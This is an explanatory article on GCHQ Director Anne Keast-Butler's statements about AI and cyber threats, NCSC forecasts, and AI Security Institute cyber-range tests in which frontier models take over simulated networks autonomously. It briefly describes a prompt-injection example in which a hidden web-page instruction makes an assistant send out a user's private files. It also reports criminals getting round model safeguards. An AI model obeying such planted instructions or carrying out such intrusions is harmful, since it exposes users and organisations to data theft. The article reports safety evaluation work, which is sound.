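# Anne Keast-Butler, Director of GCHQ, on AI-enabled threats and AI security

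## Her office and her first statements on AI, 2023 to 2024

Anne Keast-Butler has been Director of Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) since May 2023. GCHQ is the British agency for cyber security and signals intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. She has made few public statements about artificial intelligence (AI), describing it both as a tool for criminals and hostile states and as something GCHQ uses in its own work. Her first major speech as director, in Birmingham on 14 May 2024, outlined the agency's approach to AI.

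### GCHQ, the NCSC and the director

The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* gives GCHQ two functions. The first is to monitor, use or interfere with electronic emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to obtain information from them and from encrypted material. The second is to give advice on languages, cryptography and the protection of information. GCHQ may perform the first function only for national security, for the country's economic well-being where people abroad are involved, or to help prevent or detect serious crime. The Act does not restrict the advice to these purposes, and since February 2017 it has expressly allowed GCHQ to advise the general public as well as the government and the armed forces.

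Most of that public advice comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. The government created it in 2016 by combining parts of GCHQ with parts of MI5, the domestic security service. The NCSC says it publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and individuals, and helps victims of cyber attacks limit the damage and recover. It is not a regulator, according to an NCSC brochure on incidents, and its help is free and confidential. GCHQ also contributes to the National Cyber Force, a partnership between defence and intelligence that carries out cyber operations against hostile states, terrorists and criminals. The College for National Security's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025) lists cyber security as one of GCHQ's five mission areas, alongside counter terrorism, serious and organised crime, support to defence, and "strategic advantage",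 which includes countering threats from other states.

The Secretary of State, in practice the Foreign Secretary, appoints the director, who must report on GCHQ's work to the Foreign Secretary and the Prime Minister every year. The Act also makes the director personally responsible for ensuring that GCHQ does nothing to further the interests of a political party and discloses information only where its functions or criminal proceedings require it.

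That last duty largely explains why directors say so little in public. GCHQ said in a 2009 statement that it does not usually discuss its operations or methods because it depends on keeping an advantage over those who would damage British interests. Directors have become more visible since the 2013 leaks about mass surveillance. Even so, Keast-Butler said in her May 2026 lecture, whose text appears in ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026), that the head of an intelligence agency rarely speaks in public at all. A director who makes a claim about AI may well have secret evidence for it that the audience does not see.

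GCHQ (2023) announced on 11 April 2023 that the Foreign Secretary, James Cleverly, had chosen Keast-Butler to succeed Sir Jeremy Fleming. She is the 17th director and the first woman in the job. She studied mathematics at Merton College, Oxford, and came to GCHQ from MI5, where she was Deputy Director General and ran its operational, investigative and protective security work. Merton College's *Ms Anne Keast-Butler* records an earlier two-year secondment to GCHQ as Head of Counter Terrorism and Serious Organised Crime. During another secondment, in Whitehall, she helped to launch the National Cyber Security Programme. These posts gave her long experience of operations and some of cyber policy, but none was in AI research. Her statements about the technology are best read as the agency's view, which she is well placed to judge, rather than as a specialist's own findings.

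### The CYBERUK speech of May 2024

In 2024 Keast-Butler gave the keynote speech at CYBERUK, the government's yearly cyber security conference, which the NCSC runs. It was her first CYBERUK as director. In Manchester in 2025 she sat on a panel called "Transforming Resilience" with cyber officials from Germany, Japan and Singapore. The Stack's *UK ministers didn't understand national cyber resilience when elected* (2025) quotes her there on how new the subject had been to the ministers who took office in 2024. Sims's *International security chiefs to convene in Glasgow for CYBERUK* (2026) lists her among the speakers for the April 2026 conference. Conference Intel's *Opening Plenary* (2026) summarises her conversation on stage there with General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands the Ministry of Defence's cyber and specialist operations, but the summary appears to be machine-written and should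 not be used to quote her. No full text of the 2025 or 2026 appearance has been found, so the 2024 keynote is the only CYBERUK address found.

The NCSC published the text of the speech on the day it was given. American Rhetoric's transcript of Keast-Butler (2024), made from the audio, differs from that text only in minor details, such as "64 nations" for "64 countries", so she was reading from a script and the wording was deliberate.

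Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Generative AI produces new content such as text, images or video; the large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Keast-Butler spoke only of "generative AI" in 2024, but she was using the word "frontier" freely by the 2026 lecture.

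In *CYBERUK 2024*, Keast-Butler (2024) discussed cyber crime, then Russia, Iran and China, before turning to AI for little more than 200 words. She said generative AI was advancing at "an exponential rate", faster than even the people leading its development had expected, but gave no measurement to support this. She then set out three aims for GCHQ.

The first aim was to use GCHQ's expertise to help get security and safety "hardwired into AI development", which means protecting a system from the start instead of patching it once it is in use. The NCSC had already published guidelines for developing AI systems securely in November 2023, which 17 other countries endorsed. The second aim was to understand how adversaries were using AI to cause harm, or planned to. The third was to explore how AI could improve GCHQ's own capabilities. She then said that GCHQ was already using AI responsibly and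 ethically "across all parts of the intelligence and security cycle", and to strengthen its protection against cyber threats, which is slightly at odds with describing this work as exploration. She did not name a system or a task, or explain the ethical limits. She gave a few examples, such as translating foreign languages, in the May 2026 lecture that ThePrint published.

She was more specific about how AI was being misused. She said child sexual offenders were using it to create increasingly severe material, and fraudsters were using it to draft convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Unnamed "others" were using it to enhance ransomware, break into systems, spread disinformation and erode trust in democratic institutions. In response, she said, GCHQ was using its intelligence to prevent "many millions of pounds" of fraud and running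 cyber operations to remove child abuse material. She described these misuses as already happening but gave no case or count for any of them. She also spoke at length about Russian, Iranian and Chinese activity in cyberspace but did not attribute any use of AI to the three countries, although one of her three aims concerned AI in the hands of adversaries. The text does not show whether GCHQ had seen little of it by then or preferred not to reveal what it had seen.

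She said Russia and Iran posed "immediate threats", while China was "the epoch-defining challenge". Her new point about Russia was that its intelligence services had gone from tolerating hacking groups to "nurturing and inspiring" them, and in some cases seemed to be coordinating physical attacks. Iran did not always use the most advanced methods, but it was aggressive and should not be underestimated. China had built advanced cyber capabilities and could draw on a growing market of hacking firms and data brokers. GCHQ now devoted more resources to China than to any other single mission. The College for National Security's guide also uses the phrase "epoch-defining challenge" in describing GCHQ's work.

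China was also the only one of the three she wanted to cooperate with. She named AI safety, alongside climate change and safe trade, as an area where engagement would benefit both sides, and said it mattered that China had signed the declaration on AI at the first international AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the same speech she accused China of trying to shape global technology standards in its own favour, with the goal of dominance in 10 to 15 years. The two positions are compatible, since rivals may share an interest in avoiding accidents and misuse. But safety rules for AI partly depend on technical standards, so the area she picked for cooperation overlaps with one where she said China was seeking control. She did not say how Britain would keep the two apart.

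### The ransomware claim and the January 2024 forecast

Keast-Butler said that ransomware was still the most acute and pervasive cyber threat to British businesses and organisations, and that people were using AI to enhance it. The natural check on the second claim is the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, less than four months before the speech. The comparison can show whether she went further than her own agency's published judgement, but it is not an independent check, because the NCSC is part of GCHQ and its analysts draw partly on classified intelligence.

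The NCSC looked two years ahead and expressed its confidence using a scale shared by British government analysts. On that scale, "almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, "highly likely" roughly 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, and "realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. It was less certain about ransomware, judging that AI would likely contribute to the global threat.

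The reasoning behind that judgement is that AI can help ransomware criminals without improving the ransomware itself. They first have to get into a network, often by phishing. Generative AI writes lures without the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give them away, so more attempts succeed and more networks are exposed to extortion. Once inside, criminals can also use AI to sort through data quickly and pick out what is worth stealing.

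An attacker's expected gain from AI depended on skill and on the stage of the attack. The table below converts the NCSC's forecast to a scale from 0 to 4: 0 is no gain in capability, 1 is a minimal gain, 2 is a moderate gain, 3 is what the NCSC called "uplift", without a qualifier, and 4 is a significant gain. Reconnaissance means researching a target, lateral movement means spreading from one machine to others inside a network, and exfiltration means removing stolen data.

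| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Phishing and other deception, password theft | 3 | 3 | 4 (from a low base) |
| Malware and other attack tools | Realistic possibility of a gain | 1 | 2 (from a low base) |
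| Lateral movement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The NCSC expected AI to help novices most with gaining initial access to systems. It expected the more sophisticated uses to stay with attackers who had good training data, money and expertise in both AI and cyber operations, and thought advanced uses unlikely before 2025. Highly capable states were the only attackers for which it saw a realistic possibility of having enough malware to train a model to write code that security filters would miss. The table's malware row, which gives novices a moderate gain, fits poorly with the NCSC's judgment elsewhere in the assessment that any limited gain in this area was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable.

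Keast-Butler's sentence is consistent with this assessment. The NCSC had stated as fact, without giving a probability, that ransomware groups were already using AI for reconnaissance, phishing and coding, and "enhance ransomware" is a fair if loose description of that. A listener could easily have thought she meant, for instance, that AI was making the malicious software itself more powerful, but the assessment offered little support for that reading. The NCSC had itself used loose wording before she spoke. In the press release accompanying the assessment, it dropped the word "likely" and announced that AI *will* contribute to the ransomware threat. It also said in the release that most ransomware incidents come from criminals exploiting poor basic security, not from sophisticated technique.

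Keast-Butler was bolder than her colleagues about the pace of change. In May she said that the models were outrunning their makers' expectations, whereas Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, had called the use of AI in cyber attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" in that release. The statements did not contradict each other, because Cameron was talking about near-term attacks and Keast-Butler about the models. But the forecast explicitly assumed that no significant breakthrough in transformative AI would occur within the two years, and the NCSC advised keeping that assumption under review. That assumption would be doubtful if Keast-Butler was right about the models.

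The two years covered by the NCSC's forecast ended in January 2026. Its prediction about the volume of attacks has held up. *UK faces "perfect storm" for cyber security*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that speakers at CYBERUK that April described AI-enabled attacks as more numerous but not necessarily more sophisticated, with many still detectable by good monitoring. The NCSC's prediction about the technology's limits looks less accurate. In the same report, a speaker from the AI company Anthropic describes how, within a few months in 2025, attackers went from using AI as a sophisticated search tool to using it at every stage of an attack. The report also cites an estimate by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, that the capability of the strongest models was doubling every four months, down from eight, which would make growth faster than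 exponential. By then the NCSC had replaced its forecast with one that runs to 2027, in which it judged it highly likely that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of states and criminals the means of intrusion.

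## 2025: rising attacks, cheaper cybercrime and AI inside GCHQ

On 22 October 2025, seventeen months after the CYBERUK speech, Christopher Ahlberg interviewed Keast-Butler on stage at Predict Europe, a cyber security conference in London. Ahlberg co-founded Recorded Future, the security company that organises the conference and owns the news outlet The Record. The Record's *UK facing 'most contested and complex' threat in decades, warns GCHQ director* (2025) is the most detailed account of the interview. It quotes some of her claims and paraphrases others.

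Keast-Butler called the threat one of the most contested and complex she had seen in 30 years of national security work. The reasons included advances in AI, cooperation between states and a lower barrier to entry for criminals. Ransomware was still the most acute threat, as she had also said in 2024.

### The fourfold claim

Keast-Butler said there had been "over four times as many attacks to September" as in the year before, and that NCSC teams were dealing with four significant incidents a week. The weekly figure matches the NCSC's Annual Review 2025, published eight days earlier, but the fourfold rise does not.

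The NCSC sorts the most serious incidents into three categories and calls all of them "nationally significant". Category 1 is a national emergency that seriously disrupts critical infrastructure or causes loss of life. Category 2, "highly significant", covers serious harm to central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population. Category 3, "significant", covers incidents with a major impact on a single large organisation or on local government. The counts below come from the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) and, for the following year, from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*. The figure of 77 is the 89 incidents minus the 12 most severe.

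| | Year to August 2024 | Year to August 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,957 | 1,727 | down 12% |
| Incidents the NCSC helped with | 430 | 429 | flat |
| All nationally significant incidents | 89 | 204 | 2.3 times |
| Category 2, highly significant | 12 | 18 | 1.5 times |
| Category 3, significant | 77 | 186 | 2.4 times |

The NCSC recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, or 3.9 a week, up from 1.7 a week the year before. No figure in the table rose nearly fourfold. The Record paraphrased Keast-Butler as saying that "the most significant" attacks had quadrupled, which is even further from the published figures. The NCSC recorded no Category 1 incidents that year, and Category 2 incidents rose by only half.

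She most likely misspoke. The review's headline was "four a week", and in live conversation she could easily have carried the four over into the yearly comparison. Advania, an IT services company, notes that highly significant incidents went from 1 to 4 to 12 to 18 over four years, so the latest count is 4.5 times the count two years earlier. She may have had that increase in mind, although she explicitly compared one year with the last. GCHQ may also hold unpublished counts.

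Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, was also imprecise with these numbers. In the press release reproduced in ADS's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* (2025), he said that "over half" of the incidents handled were nationally significant, but the true share is 48%.

Serious incidents more than doubled while the total stayed flat, so their share of the NCSC's caseload rose from 21% to 48%. Attacks may have become more damaging, or the NCSC may have concentrated on the worst cases, but the counts don't distinguish between these explanations. They cover only incidents that the NCSC heard about and chose to help with. A few flaws in widely used products can also push the numbers up. CPO Magazine reports that three flaws, in software from Ivanti, Fortinet and Microsoft, accounted for 29 incidents. None of these published counts separates attacks that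 used AI from those that did not, so they cannot show how much AI contributed to the rise.

### What AI does for a ransomware gang

The Record's paraphrase mentions AI and the lower barrier for criminals together, but the article does not quote Keast-Butler linking the two. The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, had made that link in May 2025 in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, the successor to its January 2024 forecast.

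The earlier forecast had already covered the use of AI to research victims, write persuasive messages and sort stolen data. The 2025 assessment put much more weight on breaking into networks by exploiting known flaws.

When a software maker releases a security fix, it also reveals that the older version has a weakness, so organisations need to install the fix before attackers exploit it. The NCSC said the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly cut it further. It expected the most significant AI development in cyber security to come from finding flaws and writing code to exploit them.

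Sorting stolen data has also become more important to extortionists. The NCSC observed in its 2024 review that some gangs no longer encrypt a victim's systems and only threaten to publish what they have stolen. These gangs depend entirely on finding something damaging, which may be buried among millions of files.

The NCSC's 2025 assessment expected AI to improve existing methods of attack through 2027 instead of creating new ones. Its Annual Review in October similarly found that AI had largely been used to augment existing techniques, according to Insurance Times. In 2024, Keast-Butler had not attributed any use of AI to particular states. By the time of the 2025 review, CPO Magazine reports, the NCSC had seen all the major state-backed groups using AI, for instance to automate phishing campaigns and the stages after a break-in.

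As in 2024, the NCSC judged that only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations. Attackers able to adapt models or build their own were highly likely to get better at finding "zero-days", flaws for which no fix exists yet. The NCSC expected most other groups to use commercial or openly available models. Skilled criminals would try to get round the safeguards on those models and sell the resulting tools as a service. Novices, hackers-for-hire and hacktivists would also become more capable, but "from a low base".

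The barrier to cybercrime falls mostly because criminals can buy or rent what they could not build. In its 2024 review, the NCSC expected a growing commercial market in intrusion tools, many needing little skill to use. AI makes these tools better, but cheap cybercrime would probably have spread without it.

In the assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 (roughly 25 to 35% on its probability scale) and said skilled attackers would have to stay involved. Within the year, attackers were using AI at every stage of an attack, as the Anthropic speaker at CYBERUK 2026 described. This is not the same as an advanced attack with nobody directing it, but full automation is closer than the forecast suggested.

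### Jaguar Land Rover, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op

Keast-Butler advised companies to assume that some attacks will succeed. She asked whether firms had tested their plans, whether they had them "printed on paper somewhere", and how staff would communicate if they depended on the system they had just shut down.

The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had recently faced this kind of problem. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2 September 2025), the company said it had shut down its systems to limit the damage, and that production and sales were severely disrupted. A firm in that position loses access to its email and stored documents, including any emergency plan kept only on the network.

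On the day of the interview, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber incidents, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) had cost the UK economy about £1.9 billion. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* adds that it harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, many of them through the supply chain. Factories stood idle for over a month, and Hallam's *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (2025) reports that it was the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK. The government backed a £1.5 billion loan to support JLR's suppliers, according to Slaughter and May's *Same Warnings. Same Threats. Bigger Consequences* (2025). The same article puts the cost of the ransomware attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer at more than £300 million, and cites the Annual Review's finding that only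 14% of British businesses had reviewed the cyber risk from their immediate suppliers in the past year.

None of these accounts attributes the attacks on JLR, Marks & Spencer or the Co-op to AI. Computer Weekly links the JLR attack to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective, and CPO Magazine links the two retail attacks to DragonForce ransomware. A speaker in *Times Radio with John Pienaar* (2025), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, said that the Russian state had not directed any of the three attacks and that cybercrime was doing more harm to Britain than any hostile state. The attackers may have used AI for some routine task without anyone reporting it. The public evidence on these cases supports what Keast-Butler said about ransomware and preparation, but it doesn't show whether AI played a part.

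In her foreword to the Annual Review, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Keast-Butler used the three attacks to show that cyber threats have "real-world costs". On stage, she said such incidents had moved the conversation beyond experts who already knew it was time to act. GCHQ and the government had also written to hundreds of chief executives, including those of the 350 largest companies on the London stock market, asking them to treat cyber security as a matter for the board.

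### Language models and human decisions at GCHQ

In 2024 Keast-Butler said GCHQ was using AI throughout its work but named no tools. At Predict Europe she said staff at GCHQ, MI5 and the foreign intelligence service, MI6, all had access to large language models to help with their work. She did not say which models, how many people used them or whether staff could use them on secret material.

Her priorities had barely changed since the three aims of 2024, but GCHQ's own use of AI now had a clearer purpose: to raise productivity and free analysts for higher-value work. She also said computers can spot anomalies that "the human eye will miss".

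An anomaly is a departure from a normal pattern, such as an employee's account suddenly copying thousands of files at night. Software can watch far more activity than any team of people, but most unusual events are innocent. Suppose a system checks a million logins a day, ten of them malicious, and wrongly flags one in every thousand honest logins. Each day it will raise about a thousand false alarms and at most ten real ones. Either people sort through the alerts, or the system acts alone and locks out about a thousand legitimate users.

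Because of that trade-off, she asked the audience where there must be "a human in the loop" and where GCHQ can take people out. A human in the loop is someone who has to approve or correct a system's output before it takes effect. She called automation "really key", but The Record doesn't report an answer to her question or an example of a decision that GCHQ would always reserve for a person.

The answer presumably depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could undo it. Wrongly blocking a suspicious website for an hour is a small error, but a mistaken intelligence report that reaches a minister could be a grave one. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces intelligence assessments for the government, had already commissioned a study of that risk from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. CETaS (2024)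 spent seven months researching how officials should present "AI-enriched" intelligence to decision-makers, working across intelligence agencies, assessment bodies and government departments. The term covers any insight that comes wholly or partly from machine learning or a language model. Keeping a person in the loop does little good here if the analyst passes on a model's summary unchecked, or if the minister cannot tell that a model was involved.

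### The "bumpy" forecast

Keast-Butler expected AI to bring a net benefit in the end. She said progress would be "bumpy", with periods when "the bad guys get the upper hand" because they could use new tools in ways that GCHQ's ethical approach ruled out. She gave no example of such uses and did not say when defenders would pull ahead.

The optimistic half has some support. The NCSC expected AI to help software developers and system owners secure their products and networks, and Paul Chichester, its director of operations, said in an NCSC press release that AI offered a powerful opportunity to strengthen the country's resilience. Neither is a measurement. A defender can use AI to find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, but this helps only once the organisations running the software install the repair.

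The NCSC's evidence supports her forecast of uneven progress but points to a different cause. Its analysts saw only a remote chance, about 5% at most, that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. They therefore thought it almost certain that a "digital divide" would separate systems that keep pace with AI-enabled attacks from a large proportion that do not. Money, skills and old equipment explain that gap better than ethics does. Ethical limits also hold back some attackers, because criminals who rely on commercial models have to defeat the developers' safeguards. Her explanation applies best to attackers who use openly available models, whose safeguards they can often remove, and to states that build their own models.

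The NCSC later warned about neglected technology too. In June 2026, it judged that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old systems at scale across critical national infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. That November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that "tech on the cheap" had left British organisations exposed to AI that uncovers long-standing weaknesses. In *NCSC annual review*, Constantin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that the country had "got away with" such technology for decades.

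Ethical limits have not kept GCHQ from using the newest tools. CyberScoop reports that by May 2026 Keast-Butler was describing defences that use agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction. If attackers gain an advantage for a time, the agency's restraint will probably matter less than the number of organisations still running outdated software.

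## GCHQ's links with the AI Security Institute and AI companies

The AI Security Institute, which is separate from GCHQ, runs the British government's main programme for testing advanced AI models. But a senior GCHQ official led the institute for about a year, and the NCSC has helped it design some of its hardest tests.

### The institute and its place in government

The institute grew out of the government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which became a permanent body at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to *Nate Burnikell*, an official biography of one of its leaders. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, traces the idea to a Downing Street meeting earlier that year, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, that AI's abilities were accelerating.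 Sunak recalled that the pace was "surprising even to them". Keast-Butler made much the same remark at CYBERUK six months after the summit.

The AI Security Institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyber attacks, weapons and serious crime, rather than on bias and free speech.

The AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release, advises the British and allied governments, and researches ways to make AI safer. In mid-2026 it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff, some of them from the intelligence agencies. It has no regulatory power. The Star reports that the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. GCHQ is probably one of those agencies, but the article does not name them.

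The AI Security Institute began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham's new government disbanded in summer 2026. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, describes the pressure on ministers to explain what would happen to AI funding and strategy. The institute's website still described it as part of DSIT that autumn, but its news now comes from the Cabinet Office, which published *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) in September and *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) in October. The institute has probably moved to the Cabinet Office, although the September announcement does not say so. It would not be part of GCHQ in either department; GCHQ answers to the Foreign Secretary.

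### LASR and the San Francisco roundtable

GCHQ has a more formal role in the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership that began in late 2024. Plexal's *Director GCHQ joins LASR roundtable* (2025) lists the partners as the UK government, Oxford University, the Alan Turing Institute, Queen's University Belfast and Plexal, an innovation company. It describes GCHQ as a "key strategic partner".

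The AI Security Institute mostly studies the dangers that AI systems pose, while LASR studies how to protect AI systems from attack. An attacker might, for example, hide an instruction in a web page so that an AI assistant reading the page sends out its user's private files. Building in protection against such attacks was the first of the three aims Keast-Butler set out in 2024.

In 2025 she joined a LASR roundtable at the RSA Conference, a large cyber security event in San Francisco. Plexal, the organiser, published the meeting's conclusions but did not quote her, so she may not share them. Plexal found that investment in AI security was nearly doubling every year, while uptake of the resulting products remained limited. It wanted governments to create demand through standards and their own purchasing, and to tell industry sooner what national security agencies need. Plexal works to bring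 such products to market, so it has an interest in governments buying them. Limited uptake is still a real problem, because research into securing AI protects nobody until the organisations that use AI adopt it.

### Adam Beaumont's year at the institute

Adam Beaumont was GCHQ's chief AI officer until autumn 2025, when he became the institute's interim director. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported the appointment about a month after he started, and the institute confirmed it when asked. He replaced Oliver Ilott, the founding director, who had moved to a more senior AI post in DSIT. Beaumont had overseen work at GCHQ to understand AI threats and speed up the responsible use of AI, according to the official biography *Adam Beaumont*.

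Transformer predicted that the appointment would cement the institute's focus on national security and strengthen its partnerships with the intelligence agencies. Those partnerships could help the institute decide what to test for, since intelligence agencies know how hostile states attack networks. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw the appointment as a further step away from the institute's original priority, the safety of AI systems, and noted similar changes at its counterparts abroad.

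The institute kept working on wider safety under Beaumont. In mid-2026 its research still covered alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as intended), ways to control systems that do not, and how AI can influence people's opinions. Beaumont told The New York Times that a major fear was the technology's mimicry of human behaviour, a concern that extends beyond security. But a list of research topics does not show how the institute divides its staff and money among them, so Hersey may be partly right about its priorities. The shift began before Beaumont arrived, when the institute changed its name.

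UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reports that in August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete became director of the AI Security Institute. De Zoete is an entrepreneur who advised the Prime Minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. His appointment makes a lasting takeover of the institute by the intelligence agencies look less likely. GCHQ regained an official who had spent a year at the centre of the government's work on frontier models.

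Three months later, the institute wrote to the Prime Minister about the loss of human control over AI, in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee on 30 November, and Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) gives the transcript. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee them. It also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Hersey thought the institute was leaving these wider safety questions behind.

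These accounts document ties between the two organisations, but none quotes Keast-Butler on Beaumont's appointment or the institute, or reports her opinion of its work.

### Testing AI on simulated networks

The institute's cyber tests are the best public check on Keast-Butler's and the NCSC's statements about attackers' use of AI. The simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of them, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

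Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attacker has to chain many steps across several machines. The institute therefore built simulated networks, or "cyber ranges". In one, "The Last Ones", an attacker takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control. The institute estimates that this would take a person about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that ends in an industrial control system, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May, Mythos finished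 The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in about 3 of 10. With samples this small, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. A model with a constant 45% success rate would produce a gap of three or more between two sets of ten about a quarter of the time.

AI models also get further in a cyber attack when they use more computing power. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the attack added roughly the same amount of progress. The institute saw no point at which the gains stopped, so a model may fail a test only because it was given too little computing power.

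The Last Ones was deliberately vulnerable. Over the following months, the institute built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. It published the latest results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. All three models in the table come from OpenAI.

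| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute said the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote.

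A test like this shows whether a model can find a way through a network and carry out every step, and at what cost, but not whether it would be detected, because nobody is defending the network. The institute acknowledged that models in The Last Ones are also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, a company's security team would have about 15 hours to spot the intruder and shut it out. The test more closely resembles an attack on an organisation that has nobody watching its network overnight.

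The results also depend on the starting conditions. In April the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a further head start in the Zero Energy test. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that stop GPT-6.2 Astra from helping with cyber attacks. The results therefore show what the model can do without those safeguards, and a member of the public would get much less help from the released version.

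Safeguards offer less protection on open models because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make a model work. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts in tests by British and American evaluators, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institute estimates that leading open models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, so if that gap holds, an open model with the same cyber ability would arrive between March and June 2027.

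Zero Energy is strong evidence that the NCSC's 2025 forecast underestimated fully automated attacks, at least on networks without active defenders. The NCSC's tone had changed by December 2026, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Burnham told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals, and victims may have become better at recognising when attackers use AI, but the increase is consistent with the test results.

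### Access to models and GCHQ's undisclosed partners

The institute can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that both companies would deny the institute access to new models. In October, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, expected pre-release access to continue after a hold by the White House. The institute then tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, so at least OpenAI was cooperating again. The episode showed that US government decisions can interrupt Britain's testing of the strongest models.

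The institute's access may be incomplete. It says on its website that it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. On 30 November Burnham asked the companies to be more transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but the companies could still refuse.

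Much less is public about GCHQ's dealings with these companies. In May 2026 Keast-Butler mentioned partnerships with frontier AI companies, but GCHQ does not appear to have published the partners' names or the dates or terms of any agreements. She also has not named the suppliers of the language models that GCHQ staff use. GCHQ may be buying commercial products, getting early access to new models, sharing intelligence about threats, or some combination of these.

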